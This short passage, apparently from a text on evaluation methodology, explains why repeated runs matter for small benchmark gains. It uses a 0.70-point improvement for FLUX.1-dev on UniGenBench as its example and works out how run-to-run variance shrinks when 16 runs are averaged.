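Repeated runs matter most for small effects, such as the 0.70 points that FLUX.1-dev gained on UniGenBench when Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, twice the reported gain. Averaging 16 runs of each version would reduce it to 0.35 points.
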